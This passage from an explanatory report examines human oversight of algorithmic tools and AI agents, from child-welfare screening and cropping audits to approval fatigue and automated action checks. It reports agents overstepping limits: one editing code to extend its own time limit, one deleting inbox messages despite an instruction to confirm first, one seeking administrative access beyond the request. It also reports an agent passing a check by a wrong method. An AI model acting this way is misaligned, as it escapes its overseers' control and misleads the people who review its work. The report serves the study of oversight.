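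Los Angeles County and Illinois dropped privately developed tools after brief trials because the tools had high error rates and nobody could see how they worked. Allegheny County still uses the AFST, according to the agency's undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, which also says the county has advised other places that are considering such tools.

### When the score was wrong

For more than a year after the launch, the tool miscalculated some scores because database queries sometimes returned a zero where the family's record contained a different value. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared each with the score the screener had seen. This comparison resembled an experiment with planted errors, which would be unethical to run on real reports about children.

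The data covered 11,802 reports that the county could choose whether to investigate. Screeners clearly took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. Among reports whose correct score qualified for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners also didn't follow the tool blindly. They screened in 66% of the reports that displayed the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. They did better when the fault had made a score too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. Even when the fault had taken more than 12 points off a high-risk family's foster care score, screeners were as likely to investigate as when they saw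 a mandatory label. The investigations suggest they were right to do so. Among the reports in the 11-to-15 range that screeners sent for investigation, the county opened a case for more than half of the underscored ones, compared with 15% of the others.

Scores that were too high caused more trouble. Workers overrode 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels and 34% of all mandatory labels, so a mistake made an override only somewhat more likely. More than half of the families who got the label by mistake still had an investigator at the door. (These percentages aren't quite the hit rate and false-alarm rate from the radiology experiments, because a supervisor can have a good reason to close a report whose score is correct. For example, the county may have looked into the same allegation a month earlier.)

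The fault was also easy to compensate for, because a screener who opened the family's record could see the correct entries that the tool had read as zeros. In this study, a displayed score was "wrong" only if it differed from the one the model should have produced. The study therefore can't show whether anyone notices when the model itself misjudges certain families or when the county's records are biased.

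The workers don't seem to have discovered the fault either, although they made up for it in many cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have found it if the screen had shown the tool's inputs as well as its score. But workers might also have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped opening the original records, and then they would have caught fewer errors.

### Why these workers noticed

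Hotline screeners can know things that the tool does not, because they have talked to the caller. In many laboratory experiments, by contrast, the AI has all the information that the participant has, and often more. Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors, and saw how much the screeners' extra knowledge mattered. In one case the score was high, apparently because the tool had counted the child's father, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another the score was low, but the caller had mentioned a worrying relative who was visiting, and the tool had no record of the visit. Parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other repeatedly, and each report can raise the score. A screener who has heard both parents on the phone may recognise that the dispute is driving the reports.

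Cheng and colleagues describe a family with a score of 20, the maximum. The screener wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody, so investigating the home would have been pointless.

De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the workers had learned to read the county's records before the tool existed. At least two people consider every report, and often more do, because the staff sit close together and discuss difficult cases over the cubicle walls. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so we cannot tell which mattered most. Judging from the examples, I think the phone call did, because it supplies facts that practice with the database could not.

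This advantage may be fading. A 2022 paper on the same hotline, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job without the tool. This isn't necessarily worse, since the scores may be right. But the evidence that workers catch errors comes from the tool's first 17 months, and by the time of Kawakami and colleagues' visits, only four of the nine screeners said they had worked there without it.

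### What workers knew, guessed and worked around

The county published detailed documentation of the tool online but told its workers little about it, because it worried that they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Kawakami and colleagues found that workers investigated the tool themselves. Workers placed informal bets on what a score would be, and calculated it with and without a certain relative to see how that person affected it.

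Many of the workers' guesses were right. They believed earlier reports, criminal records and additional adults tended to raise the score, and the model's documentation largely supports this. But some thought a larger family always meant a higher score, when additional children lower it. One supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 on a second run with no apparent change in the inputs, and experiences like this made workers distrust the tool.

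Secrecy didn't entirely prevent manipulation either. One worker avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering the allegation type, for fear of raising the score unfairly. Override statistics don't count changes like this, because the worker influences the score before receiving it.

Workers also felt pressure to agree with the algorithm. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often workers overrode the mandatory label. Nobody had told the workers what rate was acceptable, but in some months they sensed that they had overridden it too often. Some said they occasionally sent a family for investigation against their own judgement. The investigators who visited these families couldn't see the score and sometimes complained about pointless assignments.

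The tool's designers hoped that making workers write down their reasons for an override would encourage reflection. The workers found it tedious. They could use the same text field to report a doubtful score, but those who got an answer were often told why the score was right, and some stopped reporting. The workers believed they disagreed with the tool less than they used to. These are the impressions of 13 people in one office, so they can't show how many families the pressure affected. They do suggest that fewer overrides don't necessarily mean the tool has improved.

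Some of the disagreement was about the purpose of the decision. Most workers wanted to know whether the child was safe now, while the tool predicts removal within two years. One screener pointed out that an investigation makes removal more likely, since only the agency can remove a child. A worker with this view may override a score she considers accurate.

### Racial disparities

Over half of the reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of the county's population is Black. Cheng and colleagues calculated that if the county had automated its decisions and investigated every child the tool scored at 15 or more, the screen-in rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The gap in the workers' actual decisions was 9 points.

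The county then sent the researchers better data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations and got these screen-in rates:

| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
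| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main result held, but the comparison between the tool's accuracy and the workers' changed. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right more often than the workers (51.0% against 46.5%). With the new data, it was right slightly less often (48.4% against 50.4%), and the researchers no longer think they can say which is more accurate.

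The table also shows that the workers' gap was almost the same before and after the tool arrived, so it would be more accurate to say that they didn't adopt the tool's disparity than that they reduced an existing one. The size of the tool's disparity depends on the cutoff. In the original data, a cutoff of 15 produced the second-largest gap of any cutoff from 10 upwards, though the workers' gap was smaller than the tool's at every one. Cheng and colleagues had chosen 15 partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as the workers ordered. In the corrected data, it would have screened in about 59% of these children, compared with the workers' 47%, so the comparison is less even than it first seemed.

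Most workers weren't trying to narrow the gap. One supervisor called the narrowing "not the intention, just the outcome". The workers believed the tool gave excessive scores to families with a long history of contact with public services, so they discounted those scores. Black families in the county have more such contact on average, so the discounting affected them most. Five screeners, though, said they considered whether racial bias had influenced who got reported.

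Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the tool-only policy is purely theoretical, because the county never meant to use the tool without people. They compared decisions on reports from 2010 to 2020, before and after the county introduced the tool. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also cut the gap in removals from home within three months roughly in half, by about 1.7 points.

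The size of the effect is uncertain. Two of the three authors helped to develop the tool, and their method assumes that the rates for Black and white children would have moved in parallel without it. Their estimate is also well above the change of 0.7 points in the table, although the table covers fewer years and counts children instead of reports. The two teams' findings are still compatible, because one team compares workers using the tool with the tool alone, and the other compares them with workers who had no tool.

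Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the reduction in disparities was concentrated among high-risk reports, for which the tool sets a default and a supervisor has to justify departing from it. This complicates the argument for discretion. The county's staff caught errors because they were free to disagree with the tool, but it seems to have reduced disparities most where disagreeing took the most effort.

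A default may not be necessary, though. In a field experiment by Grimon and Mills, *Better Together* (2025), child protection workers elsewhere received a risk score but no recommendation for some randomly selected cases. Access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children, perhaps because workers started to judge low-scoring Black children by the same standard as other low-scoring children. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, access also reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. Only 4% of the children involved with the agency were Black, so the finding on race is based on a small group.

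### Following the advice that fits a stereotype

Discretion can also make decisions less fair. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested in the Netherlands for what they call *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow algorithmic advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. In an experiment with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow a negative prediction about someone from a stereotyped minority. They did this just as much when the prediction came from a human expert, so the algorithm wasn't the cause.

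When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, the effect did not appear. They ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm used by the authorities contributed to false fraud accusations against thousands of parents. The scandal may have made the civil servants unusually careful. Officials may also be less prone to selective adherence than the public, and one experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

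De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of real bail hearings in Kentucky, in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more, and both patterns widened the racial gap in detention. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable difference in Allegheny County. After the county adopted its screening tool, screen-in rates for the highest-risk reports rose for both Black and white children, and slightly more for white children.

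### Polish job centres and Durham's custody suites

In 2014, Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined which kinds of help they could get. A counsellor interviewed each person and entered the answers, and software computed the profile. The counsellor was allowed to change it, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that counsellors did so in fewer than one case in 100. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

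Like the screeners in Allegheny County, these counsellors had independent information, because they had just talked to the affected person. But the EDPS's list of cases shows that they lacked time and, in some offices, the authority to override, which limited how much the conversation could help.

The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which police in Durham, England, introduced a few years later, is harder to interpret. It classified people under arrest by their risk of reoffending within two years, and those at moderate risk could join a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution. A custody officer made the decision. Marion Oswald and colleagues reported in 2018 that the tool classified about 63% of people correctly. If officers nearly always followed it, they must have accepted many wrong predictions.

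However, a careful officer would not necessarily have disagreed with the tool 37% of the time. Someone may reoffend because he loses his job six months later, which neither the officer nor the tool could have foreseen. A radiologist can in principle find a bleed that is already visible on a scan, but some forecasting errors result from events that happen after the official has to decide. The EDPS doesn't report how often officers followed the tool, so Durham is weaker evidence of nominal discretion than the Polish job centres.

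Even in Allegheny County, screeners working before the tool was introduced never learned what happened to the families they had investigated or turned away, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. Workers who don't learn the outcomes can still catch a wrong score if they have other information about the family. But they can't find out which of their overrides were mistakes, so years of practice may make them more confident without making them more accurate.

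### What an override rate can show

The Polish figure looks like proof of rubber-stamping, but officials would also rarely override a tool that was nearly always right. With the symbols used earlier, where p is the share of wrong outputs, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the override rate is

p × H + (1 − p) × F.

Two offices can therefore have the same override rate but make very different numbers of wrong decisions. Suppose each office processes 1,000 cases. In the first, the tool is wrong 20 times, and the staff correct 16 of these errors and overturn five correct results. In the second, the tool is wrong 200 times, and the staff also correct 16 errors and overturn five correct results. Both offices have an override rate of 2.1%, but the first makes nine wrong decisions and the second makes 189.

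The low override rate in the Polish job centres is a sign of poor oversight mainly because of what else is known about them. Where managers forbid overrides, staff may follow the profiles even when the profiles are poor. A high rate isn't evidence of good oversight either, since the Kentucky judges often overrode their tool and made outcomes more unequal. The rate also changes when managers monitor it. Allegheny's workers felt they should override less, while some of the official guidance that Green collected would push them to override more so that their decisions count as human.

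A more informative test is whether officials override wrong advice more often than correct advice. The fault in Allegheny's tool happened to let researchers check this. An office could run the same check on closed cases by changing some of the scores and asking staff who hadn't handled those cases to decide them again. It could also have staff decide a sample of new cases before seeing the advice, then look at what they do when the advice differs from their decision. Staff who know they are taking part in a test may be more careful than usual, so the results would probably be a best case.

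Generative AI makes even the override rate hard to define, because officials usually edit a draft letter or summary instead of accepting or rejecting it. In 2025 the UK government reported on a trial in which 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. Some of that time may have come from faster typing and some from reading the source documents less carefully, and a survey of time saved can't separate the two.

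## How users supervise AI agents

A civil servant who asks Copilot to draft a letter can correct it before she sends it, but an AI agent can send the letter itself. Agents act through software tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, so their users have to supervise actions as well as text. The same person usually both operates the agent and oversees it. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who adopted agents early. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by the programming website Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers said they used agents in 2025, and 59% said so in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

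### From a goal to an action

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to speed up a slow web page. A language model breaks the request into steps, such as measuring the loading time, finding the slowest database query and rewriting it. Other software carries out the steps by running commands and editing files, and the model revises the plan when something fails. At the end, the programmer receives the changed code and a record of what the agent did.

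In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) identify four points at which a user can supervise an AI agent. Before delegating a task, the user can restrict which folders the agent may open. Before the agent acts, the user can read its plan. While the agent works, the user can watch the log or answer approval prompts, which are requests to permit one action before the agent takes it. Afterwards, the user can check the code and the record of the agent's work.

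A programmer who uses an AI agent has to judge its method as well as its result, because she has let it choose how to reach the goal. A radiologist who checks a CT tool, by contrast, knows what the tool was supposed to do with the scan. An agent can misunderstand the goal, make a poor plan, or depart from a good one. Passi and Singh call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent did the "goal-plan-execution gap".

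One study divides effective oversight of agents into four components. Users need *knowledge* of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, *observation* of what it is doing, *control* over what it may do, and timely *intervention* when something goes wrong. In the products the study examined, companies mostly provided ways to intervene and some control, because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a readable account of an agent's work. But users who can't tell that something is wrong won't know when to use a pause button.

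These components largely overlap with epistemic access and causal power, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for overseers. They leave out the other two, self-control and fitting intentions, which concern whether the person is alert and wants to look. The data on approval prompts suggest this omission is serious.

### Steering, monitoring and auditing in a laboratory

Passi and Singh did part of their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists were testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex performed ordinary research tasks on videos of fruit flies. The scientists had to care about how an agent reached its result, because a correct number from an unacceptable method isn't valid evidence, so they found failures that many other users would have missed.

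*Steering* means configuring and guiding an agent before it starts. The team disagreed about how much of the scientific method to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt stated the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made helper functions. In one small experiment the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run. The project's supervisor also worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent's success would mainly reflect the scientists' thinking. Ordinary users face a similar choice, because spelling out every detail means doing much of the work themselves.

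The laboratory case is more a dilemma than a failure, but the same report also describes a failure of steering. It involved the AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI built to automate research. Its developers had limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster, so a limit like this is only effective if the agent can't change it.

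*Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent while it works and stepping in when needed. In one task, an agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk as "stance", when the leg is on the ground, or "swing", when it is in the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, checked a simple plot of the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, the data are already wrong, and he can see this in seconds. Passi and Singh recommend that companies build monitoring around cues like this one instead of showing users a scrolling log.

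But Ryo also described an error that the plot wouldn't reveal. The programming language Python starts counting at zero and MATLAB starts at one, so if an agent moves data between them without adjusting, every label can shift by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks plausible. The example also isn't quite real-time monitoring, because the team examined the results only after the agents had finished. It shows what a useful cue could look like, but not whether a user would notice it in time to stop a running agent.

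*Post-hoc auditing* means reconstructing an agent's steps after it has finished. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent's results were within the permitted margin of error, so it passed. When the team reviewed its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at about the average speed. Ryo called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and with a different fly the number could have been wrong too.

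Auditing the work of AI agents takes time and expertise. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their log was 7,230 words long. A user could ask the system to explain itself instead of reading the log, but such explanations are often incomplete or wrong.

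### How developers oversee coding agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised their AI agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company.

The developers put a lot of effort into preparation. Some maintained files of standing instructions or lists of things the agent must never delete, though others kept the default settings. They drafted plans with the agent and split large tasks into pieces they could test separately. When one developer couldn't get a satisfactory plan, he wrote the crucial lines of code himself and gave them to the agent.

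Users rarely watched the agents work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Intervening midway also didn't help much. One developer found that once an agent went wrong, the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Most of the checking took place afterwards, and it was hard work. One participant spent quite a bit of time on a change as small as a font size because someone else, in effect, had written the code. After each correction, developers felt they had to review everything again, since the agent might have altered other parts. They coped by using four shortcuts:

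- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

The agent that used one fly to represent the group skipped a step that any sensible plan would have included, which shows the danger of the first shortcut. Several developers acknowledged that the second shortcut depends on the quality of the tests, which the agent may have written itself. The fourth shortcut gives the user little chance of noticing a mistake. One developer reviewed every line of a feature in Go, thought they "looked legit", and released it, though he hadn't known the programming language a month earlier.

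Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations, because agents produce more than anyone can read. This reasonably explains why people use them, but the study didn't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. The developers also adjusted their checking to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

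Agents can now work on longer tasks, so the finding about monitoring may already be out of date. In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Monitoring may have become more common, or people may describe themselves as more watchful in a questionnaire than in an hour-long interview.

The survey also compared how developers check an agent's code with how they check its actions. Actions can do damage that never shows up in the code, such as deleting data or exposing a password. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

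Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and get tired of reviewing more prompts.

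The developers in this survey weren't a representative sample, and they reported their own behaviour. The researchers discarded almost two thirds of the 583 submissions, many because respondents had finished implausibly fast. Still, people rarely exaggerate their own carelessness, so the figures for hasty approval probably aren't overestimates.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic originally set Claude Code to ask users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) says users then developed *approval fatigue*, meaning they stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Some users turn the prompts off altogether. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions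 started with the prompts disabled.

Prompts can also be hard to judge, even for users who pay attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31, including some of the same cases, the user had approved a prompt that didn't reveal what would happen. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script it runs could contain anything.

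People may also become less critical over months of reviewing an agent's work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. But the study doesn't establish how many approved changes were faulty, and some reviewers may have learned which of an agent's changes they could safely accept.

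Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure is as ambiguous as a low override rate, because most commands are safe and users may be right to approve them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they engage more with plans than with commands. But plans may also need more changes, and rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to ask for a better one. Neither percentage measures how often users stop something dangerous.

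### A planted dangerous command

To measure that, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate automated classifier checks each action and tries to block any that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

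The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the check allowed. The other figures in the table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
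| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the check could stop a command, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the check alone would have stopped and 76 points more than the tester alone.

The testers contributed little partly because they were more likely to miss commands that the check also missed. They blocked 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. A second reviewer adds less than their hit rate suggests if both reviewers tend to miss the same cases. Taib and colleagues found a similar overlap in breast screening.

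Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Unless the command's position was random, testers who saw it late may have differed in other ways, such as by clicking through prompts faster from the start.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, a change that also lets its product work longer without interruption. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command couldn't destroy anything of their own, and they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Developers working on their own company's database might read the prompts more carefully. But even if they blocked four times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would block about 54%,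 still far fewer than the check, so the ranking is more convincing than the exact figures.

The company's data from real use provide weaker support. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their mode, so those who picked auto mode may have given their agents different work. The percentage for auto mode would also look lower if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in that mode, even if auto mode prevented no harm.

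The check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, according to Anthropic's March engineering post as reported by gu-log (2026), a site that summarises technical articles. If one command in 10,000 were dangerous, then at the rates Anthropic reports, the check would wrongly block about 45 safe commands for every dangerous one it stopped. This may be acceptable, because after a block Claude usually tries another way or asks the user, while a deleted database may be gone for good. But the two rates come from different tests several months apart, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, so the overall drawbacks of the two methods can't be compared.

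The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the check also allowed 11% of the planted commands. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The testers' results give little reason to think such a review will help if it is just another approval prompt.

### Whether agents weaken their overseers

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that badly designed prompts are only part of the problem, because "oversight degrades the overseer". An overseer has to understand the task, track what the agent is doing and think critically about it, but delegating the task weakens these abilities. Bainbridge made the same argument about industrial plants, but people overseeing AI agents may also be trying to get their own work done.

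They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems. If tired users approve any plan that is fluent and easy to skim, a company that treats those approvals as success may train its agents to write more plans like that. Later users would then find it even easier to approve plans without thinking.

The evidence for this argument is stronger on fading attention than on lasting loss of skill. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% and the reviewers' falling number of comments both suggest that attention fades. But the testers would still have known after an afternoon that a certain command deletes files, and a break might restore their attention. For lasting loss of skill, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi rely on users' own accounts and on research into other automation and other uses of AI, including studies of doctors. Much of this evidence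 concerns people who let AI do a task, not people who check its work. Checking can even be instructive, as some of the statistics tutors found when they read the learning assistant's answers. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper doesn't identify a system in which it has happened.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that people's adaptation to search engines does not show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission in the middle of carrying out a plan. Adaptation may also weaken oversight. The experienced reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* had adapted, and they approved more and commented less.

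For individual users, the paper proposes letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before showing all the changes, so that the user can judge related actions together. For employers, it proposes breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. Employers could also plant known errors, much as Anthropic did with the testers, and give people a rest when they start missing these errors. This would directly measure how often overseers catch errors. But it is also workplace surveillance, and people might learn to recognise the planted errors instead of the real ones.

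### Limits, plans and automated checks

Another response is to divide the work so that people would set an agent's limits and review its plans, while software would check the individual actions. This would draw on the user's knowledge of what she wanted, which only she has. The call screeners in Allegheny County could correct their tool because they had spoken to the caller. Similarly, a programmer can compare a plan with what she intended, but she can hardly do so with a line of shell commands. The developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues already intervened mostly because the agent's work didn't match what they wanted. They stepped in when the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command as a reason.

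Baum and Laux use the term "anticipatory oversight" for setting limits before an agent acts, and they expect it to remain workable when agents act too fast for anyone to follow. But people have to be willing to set limits. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. The participants supervised a simulated assistant that attempted 18 actions over a day of emails and travel. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

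One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the actions that an automated check flagged. The third wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The first group blocked 60% of the unrequested actions, the second 54% and the third about 40%.

The rules failed mainly because they left most decisions to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Perhaps writing rules made them feel protected. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan assigned some later participants to the rules group instead of randomising them. Not every approval was a mistake. All 31 people in the rules group who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight allowed it, and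 many may have wanted the call.

In the second group, the automated check referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but users still approved 46% of these requests, which looked the same as any other prompt. An automated check may therefore achieve little if it only refers suspicious actions to a person. Claude Code's auto mode blocks the action first, but it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so users have to make the decisions in the sessions where the check has blocked the most actions.

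Limits also have to be enforced by software. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete messages from her real inbox. A separate program can block a deletion even when the agent doesn't follow its prompt, but the program has to recognise what each tool does. Yan built one that used a language model to sort tools by their consequences, and in a simulation it missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

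Reviewing the plan has a similar weakness, because the agent may depart from it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommends that limits stay in force when an agent changes its plan, and that permission systems distinguish what an agent may do from what the user asked it to do. For example, an agent may have permission to delete files when the user only asked it to rename one. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. A check detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

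Individual users can do little about most of this because they don't design the check and may not know what it lets through. Passi and Singh therefore address their recommendations to the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them. They want builders to let users click on part of an output to see the steps that produced it, to explain what each setting does, and to choose what to display according to the user's expertise and the task. For example, an expert doing high-stakes work may need the full record, while a novice may do better with a summary and an alert.

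Before adopting an agent, deployers should insist on access to logs and the right to an independent assessment. They should also decide in advance what counts as an incident, and include results that an agent reached by an unacceptable method, even if nothing was deleted or leaked. Someone needs the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its passwords or demand a rerun, and paid time to do it. Passi and Singh haven't tested whether organisations that follow this advice catch more failures. But for the scientists who discovered the single fly, checking the agent's method was part of the job. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent mode, it told users "you're always in control". This makes users responsible for checking the agent without giving them the time or tools to do it, and could make them moral crumple zones when an agent fails.

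## How users and affected people challenge AI systems

A person supervising an AI agent can stop it, but someone whose loan application a bank's software rejected, or whose photo a social network cropped badly, can only challenge the system from outside. Users can test a system together and publish what they find, and a person can contest a decision the system made about them. Neither activity is human oversight in the strict sense, because no organisation assigns these people to monitor the system. Motahhare Eslami still called users' investigations "everyday oversight" in her talk at the seminar that Langer and colleagues reported on, because users often notice harms that formal audits miss.

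### From a cropped photo to a changed product

HCI researchers use the term *everyday algorithm auditing* for users investigating a system's behaviour themselves. It usually starts when someone notices something odd while using the system. Other users hear about it, try to reproduce it and argue about the cause. Sometimes the company then changes something.

In 2018 Twitter began cropping the photos in people's timelines with an algorithm that predicted where a viewer would look first. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) explains that the algorithm had learned from recordings of human eye movements. It scored every region of a photo and centred the crop on the highest-scoring one. In autumn 2020, users noticed that the previews of some photos of a white person and a Black person showed only the white person.

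*Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) describes how users then investigated together. They tested the cropping on various images, posted evidence for and against a bias, and suggested new explanations. They didn't need the code, because anyone could post a picture and look at the preview.

Twitter replied that its own testing had found no evidence of racial or gender bias, but that it had "more analysis to do", according to NPR's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* (2020). Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes this testing. The company combined two faces from different groups in one image, in random order, and recorded which face the algorithm preferred, repeating this 200 times for each pair of groups.

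Two hundred trials are too few to detect a small bias reliably. In 95% of such tests, an unbiased algorithm would choose a given group between about 43% and 57% of the time. Twitter later ran a larger test and found a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people. If this means that the algorithm chose the white face 54% of the time, a test of the original size would detect the bias only about one time in five. The first test was therefore weak evidence that users were wrong.

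Twitter published the new results in May 2021:

| What users suspected | What Twitter measured |
|---|---|
| The crop favours white people over Black people | A 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people (7% among women, 2% among men) |
| It favours men over women | An 8% departure in favour of women |
| It focuses on women's chests or legs | About three in 100 images of each gender cropped away from the head, typically to something like the number on a sports jersey |

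Users were right about race, but Twitter found the opposite of what they suspected about gender and no evidence that the crop objectified women. A few striking photos are a good reason to test a system, but they can't show how often the problem occurs. Twitter was testing its own product, though it released its code and a paper, *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), so that others could repeat the analysis.

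Twitter concluded that people should decide how to crop their own photos. Instead of relying on a fairer cropping algorithm, it changed its phone apps to show standard photos in full, with an accurate preview before posting. This gave people control over how they appeared, which they would not have had even with an algorithm that treated every group equally.

### What users notice and experts miss

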